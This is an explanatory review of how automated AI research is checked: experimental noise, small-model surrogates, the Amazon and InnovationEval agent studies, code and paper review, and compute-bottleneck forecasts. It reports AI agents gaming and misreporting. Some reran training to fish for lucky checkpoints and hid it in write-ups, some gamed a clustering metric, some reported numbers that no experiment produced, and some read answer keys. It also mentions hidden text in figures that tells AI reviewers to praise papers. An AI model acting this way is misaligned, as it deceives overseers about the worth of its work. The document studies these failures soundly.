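Larger experiments usually get far fewer repeats. *DAGent* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer hard research questions, trained each version with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 1.6 percentage points. By the formula, three runs of each version can reliably detect only gains of about 2.3σ, or 3.7 points when σ is 1.6. If the true gain were 0.5σ, the false negative rate would be about 90%.

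Gains that look meaningful can also fall within run-to-run noise. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents improve by studying records of their own earlier work. With one DeepSeek model, the gains that met the benchmark's rules were 2.5 to 7.5 points. None exceeded the run-to-run range for its seed, which was as wide as 17.5 points.

Running more seeds doesn't fix a faulty comparison. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces many recently published gains to two software bugs that weakened the standard method used as the baseline. One bug silently dropped part of the training data from each update. Every rerun would have repeated the error, so the new methods would still have scored higher.

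### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A company often can't train a frontier model twice to test one idea, so its researchers test the idea on small models and use the results to predict what would happen in the full training run. The small-model test is a surrogate verifier for the full run.

Even intermediate tests take a lot of computing power. OpenRSI, a project that builds test tasks for AI research agents, lists 18,432 hours on an H100 processor for one run of its sample pre-training task, whose largest model has about 2.5 billion parameters. The same processor time would cover about 221,000 five-minute experiments.

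A short training run can favour changes that don't help in longer ones. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of AI agents working on the five-minute task from *autoresearch*. The agents lowered the model's error from 0.99476 to 0.97769 bits per byte, a measure of how well it predicts text. More than half of the improvement came from halving the batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, which gave the model twice as many updates in the same time. Longer runs often benefit from larger batches, so this change might have to be reversed for a longer run.

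The next stage of training can also change which version of a model is best. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. They usually start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned version with the highest score, but Aphale and Liu (2026) show that this can be the worst choice. A model fine-tuned too much gives nearly the same answer every time, so all its attempts at a problem get the same score and it has no differences in score to learn from.

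*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports a similar reversal, in which training only on short examples may raise the score after fine-tuning but often gives a worse model after reinforcement learning. The study also found that predictions based on the model's loss on new examples, and on whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts, matched the final results much more closely than predictions based on the usual score. Aphale and Liu's remedy is to measure how varied the model's answers are, which requires no reinforcement learning.

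Some small-scale discoveries do carry over to larger models. The Muon optimizer, a rule for updating a model's weights, came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 later adopted it. To make such transfer more likely, the rules of nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small language models, require a change to be "principled enough to generalize across model depths". *MLS-Bench* has 140 research tasks in which an AI system must likewise show that its improvement holds in different settings and at different scales.

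Outside such benchmarks, the field has no agreed way to decide what carries over. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, points out that researchers still rely on variants of PPO, a reinforcement learning method from about 2016. Vinitsky argues that better methods don't displace it because researchers can't turn benchmark results into a shared ranking. But PPO would also survive if its rivals were only slightly better, so its continued use is weak evidence on its own.

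### What Karpathy's loop found

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 of the five-minute *autoresearch* experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The count alone is weak evidence that the changes helped. If all 700 had been useless and Karpathy had tested each at the 5% level, about 18 would have looked like significant improvements by chance. The loop instead compares each change with the best score so far. This is stricter than a single comparison with a fresh run, which would accept useless changes half the time. The best score is harder to beat because it may itself be lucky.

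The better evidence comes from a larger model. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that all the improvements transferred from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy had already tuned this code well, yet the agent found oversights, such as a missing scaling factor that left the model's attention spread too thinly. Schmid notes that this wasn't a controlled study, and a 24-layer model is still tiny by frontier standards.

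Finding good changes faster doesn't always lead to a better result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their experience from earlier tasks with agents that started afresh. Keeping experience clearly improved the final scores of only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 7.6 points on average. The other four models' scores rose or fell by less than a point. One possible reason is that an agent may find a strong candidate but submit a weaker one that overfits the data it could see.

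### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe using Karpathy's method on two models for Amazon's book recommendations. They ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

The first model matches books that the same customers tend to buy. It represents each book as a list of 128 numbers and recommends the six books with the closest lists. The team scored it by how often those six included a customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work, and the agents' best version reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high.

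That figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' result, with a standard deviation between dates of 0.28 points. The published headline figure is therefore inflated, but the gain is much too large to come from a lucky date. Testing one trained model on different dates doesn't show how much the score would vary if the team trained it again, but that variation would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 2.4 points.

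Each experiment on the matching model took 9 to 19 hours on several processors, so running sixty in sequence would take 23 to 48 days. About 18% failed for technical reasons, such as running out of memory. A proper test of a single change worth half a standard deviation would have taken 126 experiments, twice as many as the team ran on this model in the whole campaign, so a loop this slow can only be used to look for large gains.

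Chandran and colleagues got more from each experiment by adding agents to support the one that wrote the code. The coding agent alone stalled at a score of 4.17%. A second agent, which corrected each program before it ran, helped raise the score to 5.48%, and a third, which suggested a new direction whenever progress stopped, helped raise it to 6.90%. In its first deployment, the correcting agent fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left a job running on a single processor for more than ten hours. The team added these agents one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from running more experiments.

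The second model sorts similar books into nested groups. Each experiment took only 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 1/760 as much as one on the matching model. The main score, based on how similar the books in each group were, rose from 0.348 to 0.735. The team retested the main design changes on a larger data set before keeping them, and they held up.

But the agent had also found that it could raise this score by creating more and more groups, many with only one book. The team added limits and more measures of usefulness, but adding checks stopped helping because the targets for a usable set of groups conflicted. In more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three targets at once, and the team solved the problem with a separate processing step outside the model.

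Amazon chose both scores because they had correlated with its online results in the past, but neither measures whether customers buy more books. The gains held up on new dates and larger data sets. Trials with real customers, the test that matters most to the company, were still under way when the paper came out.

### InnovationEval

Karpathy's and Amazon's agents improved an existing system against a score. Epoch AI, a research organization, set a harder task in InnovationEval, where agents had to invent a training method, write the code, and run and interpret experiments to show that it worked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

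The agents had to match the performance gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but they could use a different method. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in either model's training data.

Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of it, but it made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from picking lucky results. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

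Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. This gave them more checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, from which to pick a lucky one. This is the selection effect described earlier, but the transcripts show that these agents knew it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

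The agents' write-ups obscured most of this. Fable 5 briefly mentioned the reruns for some of the measurements, and Sol left them out. Both described at length their own methods, which had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, so the agents saved less human work than their output suggested.

Newer models appeared while Epoch AI was preparing the results, and these had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

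Those attempts are the most useful part of the study for judging what limits AI research. If an agent already has the idea, a shortage of ideas can't explain why it falls short. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. The amount of checking could be one too, since nobody varied the budget. If a training run took 24 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours would cover 125 runs, barely enough to test one gain of half a standard deviation. But agents that use part of their budget trying for lucky results would probably waste part of a larger one as well.

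InnovationEval has covered only one target paper and a few attempts, so another paper could give a quite different percentage. The comparison is also biased against the agents, since researchers published SDPO because it worked, and a typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not find anything as good either. SDPO's gain is a somewhat uncertain standard, because researchers have been proposing self-distillation methods faster than anyone compares them. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) warns that without direct comparisons, a growing number of reported gains may not show which ideas are worth pursuing.

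Other studies have found similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reviewed agents' solutions to long AI research tasks, judged three (1.2%) novel, and found that 16 (6.3%) exploited shortcuts in the evaluation.

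Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Models have improved quickly at choosing experiments too. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight research problems and had each model design experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If experiments limit the pace of research, this saving is like having 2.3 times as many processors.

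Sherburn finds that this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the pace hasn't changed when measured by final scores. The results don't contradict InnovationEval, because the models in *TasteVal* received a problem and a capable programmer, while InnovationEval's agents had to do the whole project, including writing an honest report.

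### Getting by with fewer evaluations

Another way to save computing is to stop bad experiments early. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) does this in a version of Karpathy's loop and reports up to 2.4 times as much progress from the same number of samples. It concludes that such research is limited by available computing rather than by people's time. Early stopping can also produce false negatives, because a method that learns slowly at first may end up performing best.

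Researchers can also use a surrogate to choose which experiments to run. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) combined a language model with a statistical model that predicts the results of untried changes. On the *autoresearch* task, the combination reached an error of 0.934 bits per byte, while the language model alone stalled at about 0.956.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the performance test from the search entirely. It applies this idea to coding agents that rewrite the instructions, tools and control code around a fixed language model. Earlier systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, test each new version on programming tasks and build on versions that do well.

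The new system, ELITE, reads the agent's code instead. In each round, it looks for weaknesses and proposes seven changes, then makes each one in a separate copy of the agent. Automatic checks confirm that the copies compile, load and have the required parts. The language model then reads the copies that pass, works out which changes overlap or conflict, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, including a short trial of its basic functions, it replaces the old one. ELITE never measures how well an agent solves programming tasks.

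Ren and colleagues ran each system three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in their searches, and the final scores on that benchmark come from the same 60 tasks. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks while searching.

| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task evaluations per search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
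| Time per search | – | 43.2 hours | 15.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Cost per search | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

On the 60 tasks, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the best system. It was clearly ahead on the other benchmarks, where the older systems hardly improved on the starting agent, probably because they had adapted to the tasks they were repeatedly tested on. A variant that tested seven versions per round and kept the best one showed the same pattern, scoring 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, although it ran only once. These results count against repeated testing on a few tasks at least as much as against testing in general. Nobody tried a search that used fresh tasks in every round.

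Skipping the tests worked partly because most of the proposals were good. In one search, the researchers later scored the seven copies from the first round that replaced the agent. Six solved 77% to 83% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the starting agent. The seventh solved 3%, so choosing blindly could also have produced a much worse agent. Without the automatic checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

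The search also cannot detect when it has made the agent worse. ELITE replaced its agent five times over ten rounds, and two rounds lowered the agent's score. The first replacement brought the agent to 81.7%, and all the later rounds together added only 5 points. As easy improvements run out, a larger share of changes will be useless or harmful, and reading code is a poor way to find the few that help. Judging a new training method this way would be even harder, because its effect usually shows only when a model trains with it.

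*SelfSearch* (2026) describes another search that works without scores. The search cost $4.03, and its agents scored 1.6 to 4.2 points higher than the original when a different language model ran them. In both studies, the researchers tested the agents on benchmark tasks after the search ended and found that they had improved.

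## Review by people and by AI models

ELITE's developers could run a benchmark at the end, but some questions about a candidate have no such test. A program can pass every test and still be too tangled to change safely. A correct result may already be in the literature, and a careful experiment may answer a question that doesn't matter. A person or, now often, a language model has to read the work and judge it.

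### Code that fewer people read

The clearest figures on human review come from software companies. Engineers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that a colleague can comment on and approve before it joins the main code.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become "a new bottleneck". Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The report suggests that review limited output, but it doesn't say how long changes waited or whether adding reviewers would have increased output. Staff also had far more ideas than they could pursue, so reviewers weren't the only scarce resource.

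In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues link about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and they can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

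The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. AI reviewers made up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

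The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed flat despite the loss of human reviews. Either the AI reviewers caught enough of the serious mistakes, or the lost reviews had rarely prevented a revert. Reverts are a crude measure, though, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

Human attention was therefore scarce at this company, but it didn't limit output, because the company accepted changes that had received less attention. Review still slowed some changes. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size.

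Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting by contributor removed that gap, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the study found no AI-written pull requests, so AI agents can't fully explain why it is low.

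Work other than review can also delay a release. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. The other 64% could include review, testing, design and deciding what to build. Some of the extra coding activity may also have been of little use. The finding suggests that something other than writing code limits releases, but it doesn't show that review is the limit.

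### What AI code reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool that sends several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request, then tries to confirm each bug before reporting it. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic adopted the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Each change still has to wait for a person to decide whether to approve it.

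Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The true share may be higher, since a busy engineer can ignore an incorrect finding without marking it. The figure also leaves out bugs the tool missed.

In its June report, Anthropic estimated that AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, which suggests that AI review can catch some bugs that people miss. This is a good reason to add AI review to human review, but a weaker reason to replace human review, because the estimate doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch would be missed by the AI.

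### Judging research proposals

Whether a research proposal is worth pursuing is harder to settle than whether a program has a bug, because nobody can carry out every proposal and compare the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this judgement about AI safety research, where poor checks could affect safety as well as the speed of research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored each from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs with one preferred proposal in each. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

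Random guessing would match 50% of pairs on average, and would match 60% or more of 92 pairs about one time in 26. Picking the best of several models makes a lucky score even more likely. Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), supports this doubt. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. There are too few pairs to show that newer models have worse judgement than Fable 5, but the results give no sign of progress.

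TASTE measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points when it disagreed with them. Filtering for strong confidence makes the labels more consistent but can't make them correct. A better but much more expensive test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals and see which produced useful results.

Models do better when somebody else has chosen the question, as in Sherburn's tests. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

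*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with human papers from 2026. The proposals covered four research areas and came from six models that had read only literature available in 2025. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that no human paper shared. Matching human work still isn't proof of quality, since an unusual idea could be an overlooked opportunity.

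Anthropic's own test shows how much the choice of cases matters. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. In 64% of these cases, another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would beat researchers overall only if the researchers had gone off course in more than two-thirds of cases.

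### Reading the paper or reading the code

Reviewers may not be able to tell from the text of a finished paper that its results are wrong, even though having results makes a paper seem easier to judge than a proposal. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers at about $9 each, then compared several ways of reviewing them.

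One AI reviewer read only the papers and scored them on the 0–10 scale used by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 estimated for a typical human submission. Three other AI reviewers could also read each paper's code, logs and output files. Their scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, depending on which agent wrote the paper.

Human inspection explained much of the problem. The text didn't match the files in 31% of Claude Code's papers. Some of these papers reported numbers that the experiments hadn't produced, and others described methods missing from the code. The mismatch rate was 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Like the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval, these papers looked better than the experiments behind them.

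The lower scores don't precisely measure the value of reading the files, because the paper-only reviewer was a different system with different instructions. A cleaner test would give one reviewer the same papers with and without the files. The mismatches are stronger evidence, since a made-up number can look plausible until somebody opens the output file.

The paper-only reviewer was also poor at sorting human papers. It favoured 76% of those ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected. At ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, only 41% of the papers it favoured would be accepted papers. Human reviewers' scores separated the two groups much better, but they had an unfair advantage because ICLR had used them to make its decisions.

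A much larger experiment found a similar weakness. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Agents in one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

The journal's text-only referees spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They were therefore almost as likely to object to a corrected draft as to a faulty one.

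During an outage that stopped the referees, the journal's AI editor read the code behind three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious mismatch between code and claims in each. One program looked up answers in the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significantly better than chance or the study's comparison.

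Running the code can also show which criticisms matter. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor, so the labels were an imperfect guide to which criticisms mattered.

Running an experiment's code doesn't show what its result means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as evidence that self-improvement had collapsed.

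### Checking whether a result is new

The same experiment compared the agents' studies with recent human preprints, which two Gemini models rated 0.39 points higher for novelty on a 10-point scale. The gap was much wider in a second comparison, in continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In that field, 90% of 166 human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. But these human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which select for novelty. The first comparison avoids that bias but relies on AI judges.

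A reviewer also has to know what others have already done. According to Torres, René Bekkers tested whether fifteen AI literature search tools could find 48 known replication studies about charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all fifteen together found only half. A reviewer who relied on these tools could easily mistake an old result for a new one.

### Reducing shared mistakes

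An AI review costs four cents, so AI reviewers can read nearly everything that AI authors write. The harder problem is that a reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the author's mistakes. About two-thirds of the agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents shared blind spots.

Running the code helps because the paper's persuasiveness doesn't affect the program's output. But the reviewer still has to choose what to run, and can overlook the same possibility the author did.

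Using different model families also helps somewhat, and MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that Torres describes, uses them where possible. But different models can still share a weakness. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't have counted as a strength. Some authors have also hidden text in published figures that tells AI reviewers to praise the paper, and this could influence any model that reads it, whichever company built it.

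People can catch some of these shared errors with spot checks. Suppose 2% of the candidates that AI reviewers approve are bad. If people carefully check 150 approved candidates chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. That sample size works whether the AI reviewers approved ten thousand candidates or a million, so human checking doesn't have to grow with AI output.

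Spot checks measure how reliable the AI reviewers are, but they leave most of the bad candidates in place. If 2% of a million approvals are bad, a sample of 150 will contain about three of the 20,000 bad ones. People also have to recognize the errors, which may be difficult if they don't understand the work.

### Limits on what people have to read

Institutions can also protect reviewers' time by limiting what they receive. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted several experimental rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the main reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

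STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions. The previous two conferences received about 800 papers each, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. The limit may have stopped a few people from sending dozens of papers, but it can't control the total if many more people submit.

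Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names. Publishing them lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality, which may save some of the time the extra papers take. The committee still expects reviewers to evaluate the work themselves.

The most unusual rule requires a human author to explain the paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching each one once would take about 555 to 830 hours in total, or six to eight hours per committee member, which is far less work than checking the proofs.

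A video talk tests whether an author understands the result, which even a formally verified proof doesn't show, but it can't establish that the proof is correct. Reviewers may also reject a good paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

ICLR has a larger version of the same problem. STOC's organizers put ICLR's submissions at 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. ICLR decided to limit papers from groups of authors who supply no reviewers. In the previous year, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the program committee. The authors' reviewing record is therefore a rough surrogate verifier. Using it can also exclude good work, since ICLR says that many papers in this group were excellent.

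MoltJournal instead requires agents to earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. This lets the number of reviews grow with the number of papers, but the editor still has to judge whether the reviews are good enough.

Hiring committees face a similar backlog. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) discusses a proposal from theoretical computer science faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. With 200 applicants, a committee would consider at most 600 recent works, however many papers AI helped each person write. Candidates would also do some of the checking themselves, because a fourth paper would help only if it were better than one of the other three.

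## How fast automated AI research can go

An AI company that wants faster progress has to test more ideas. It tests most of them with training runs and similar experiments, so the number it can test depends on its research compute, the processor time it sets aside for experiments. AI agents can do a growing share of the other work, such as proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Forecasters call this work cognitive labour, whether people or machines do it.

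Forecasts of automated AI research differ over what happens when labour grows much faster than compute. If labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, AI systems could improve the software behind their successors, which would then do the next round of research faster. The extreme version, in which progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion. If nothing can replace the experiments, extra labour soon adds little, and the pace depends on how fast companies can add processors.

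### Labour and compute in one formula

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies a formula that economists use to describe how workers and machines combine. It is called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the pace of software progress, and each equals 1 today. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of either input caps Y, however much the other grows. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of K and L, just as the number of checks in the formula for D was the smaller of g and m/s.

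Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2, and compute stays at 1. With ten times as much labour, L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5^−5, or 32. In this case, adding AI researchers without adding compute could never make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

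The table shows the speed-up for other values of ρ, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the speed-up is between 2.4 and 3.2 for every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0. Measurements from the early stages of automation are therefore weak evidence of whether the speed-up has a ceiling, or where that ceiling is.

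According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. A study of American manufacturing gives a ρ of about −0.4. The ceiling also depends on a, which Forethought treats as less important. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 6 if a is 0.7 and rises to about 410 if a is 0.3.

### Estimates from four AI companies

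Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute's share of spending rises as it gets cheaper, companies are using it in place of labour, and the two are substitutes. If its share falls, the two are complements.

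Companies shifted their spending towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. Any σ above 1 means that the two are substitutes, so there would be no ceiling on the speed of research.

They then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Spending shifted towards experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.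 If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant across companies and years. The first estimate has better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. There are only 27 yearly observations in total, too few for either estimate to settle the question.

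In their model, the answer strongly affects how fast algorithms improve. The quality of a company's algorithms, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F combines compute and labour as in the formula above. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain gets harder as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the progress. Better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on the same processors, so L grows with A.

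If labour and compute are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is more than 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, the sum is 1.2 and progress keeps accelerating. If labour and compute are complements, F has a ceiling, and progress explodes only when φ alone is more than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

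### Why compute limits may be weaker than they look

Forethought argues that the economic estimates make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Most measure the short-term effects of changing the ratio of workers to machines by about a factor of two. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades.

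The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how good they are. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but talent probably matters more in research than on an assembly line.

More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same processors. The ceiling in the formula is proportional to K, so a method that halves the compute each experiment needs effectively doubles K and raises the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 64 times today's pace. Better judgement about which experiments to run has the same effect. The 2.3-fold saving in Sherburn's tests would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74.

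A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of them if companies use those gains to train more capable models. Forethought answers that for ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require experiments of that size. It doesn't show that experiments can keep shrinking relative to the largest models, since researchers may already have made the easiest reductions.

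Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply maximum speeds that seem implausibly low. Forethought therefore infers ρ from a guess about the maximum speed, not from a measurement of how well labour can replace compute. That guess draws on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and speeding up every part of the code. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

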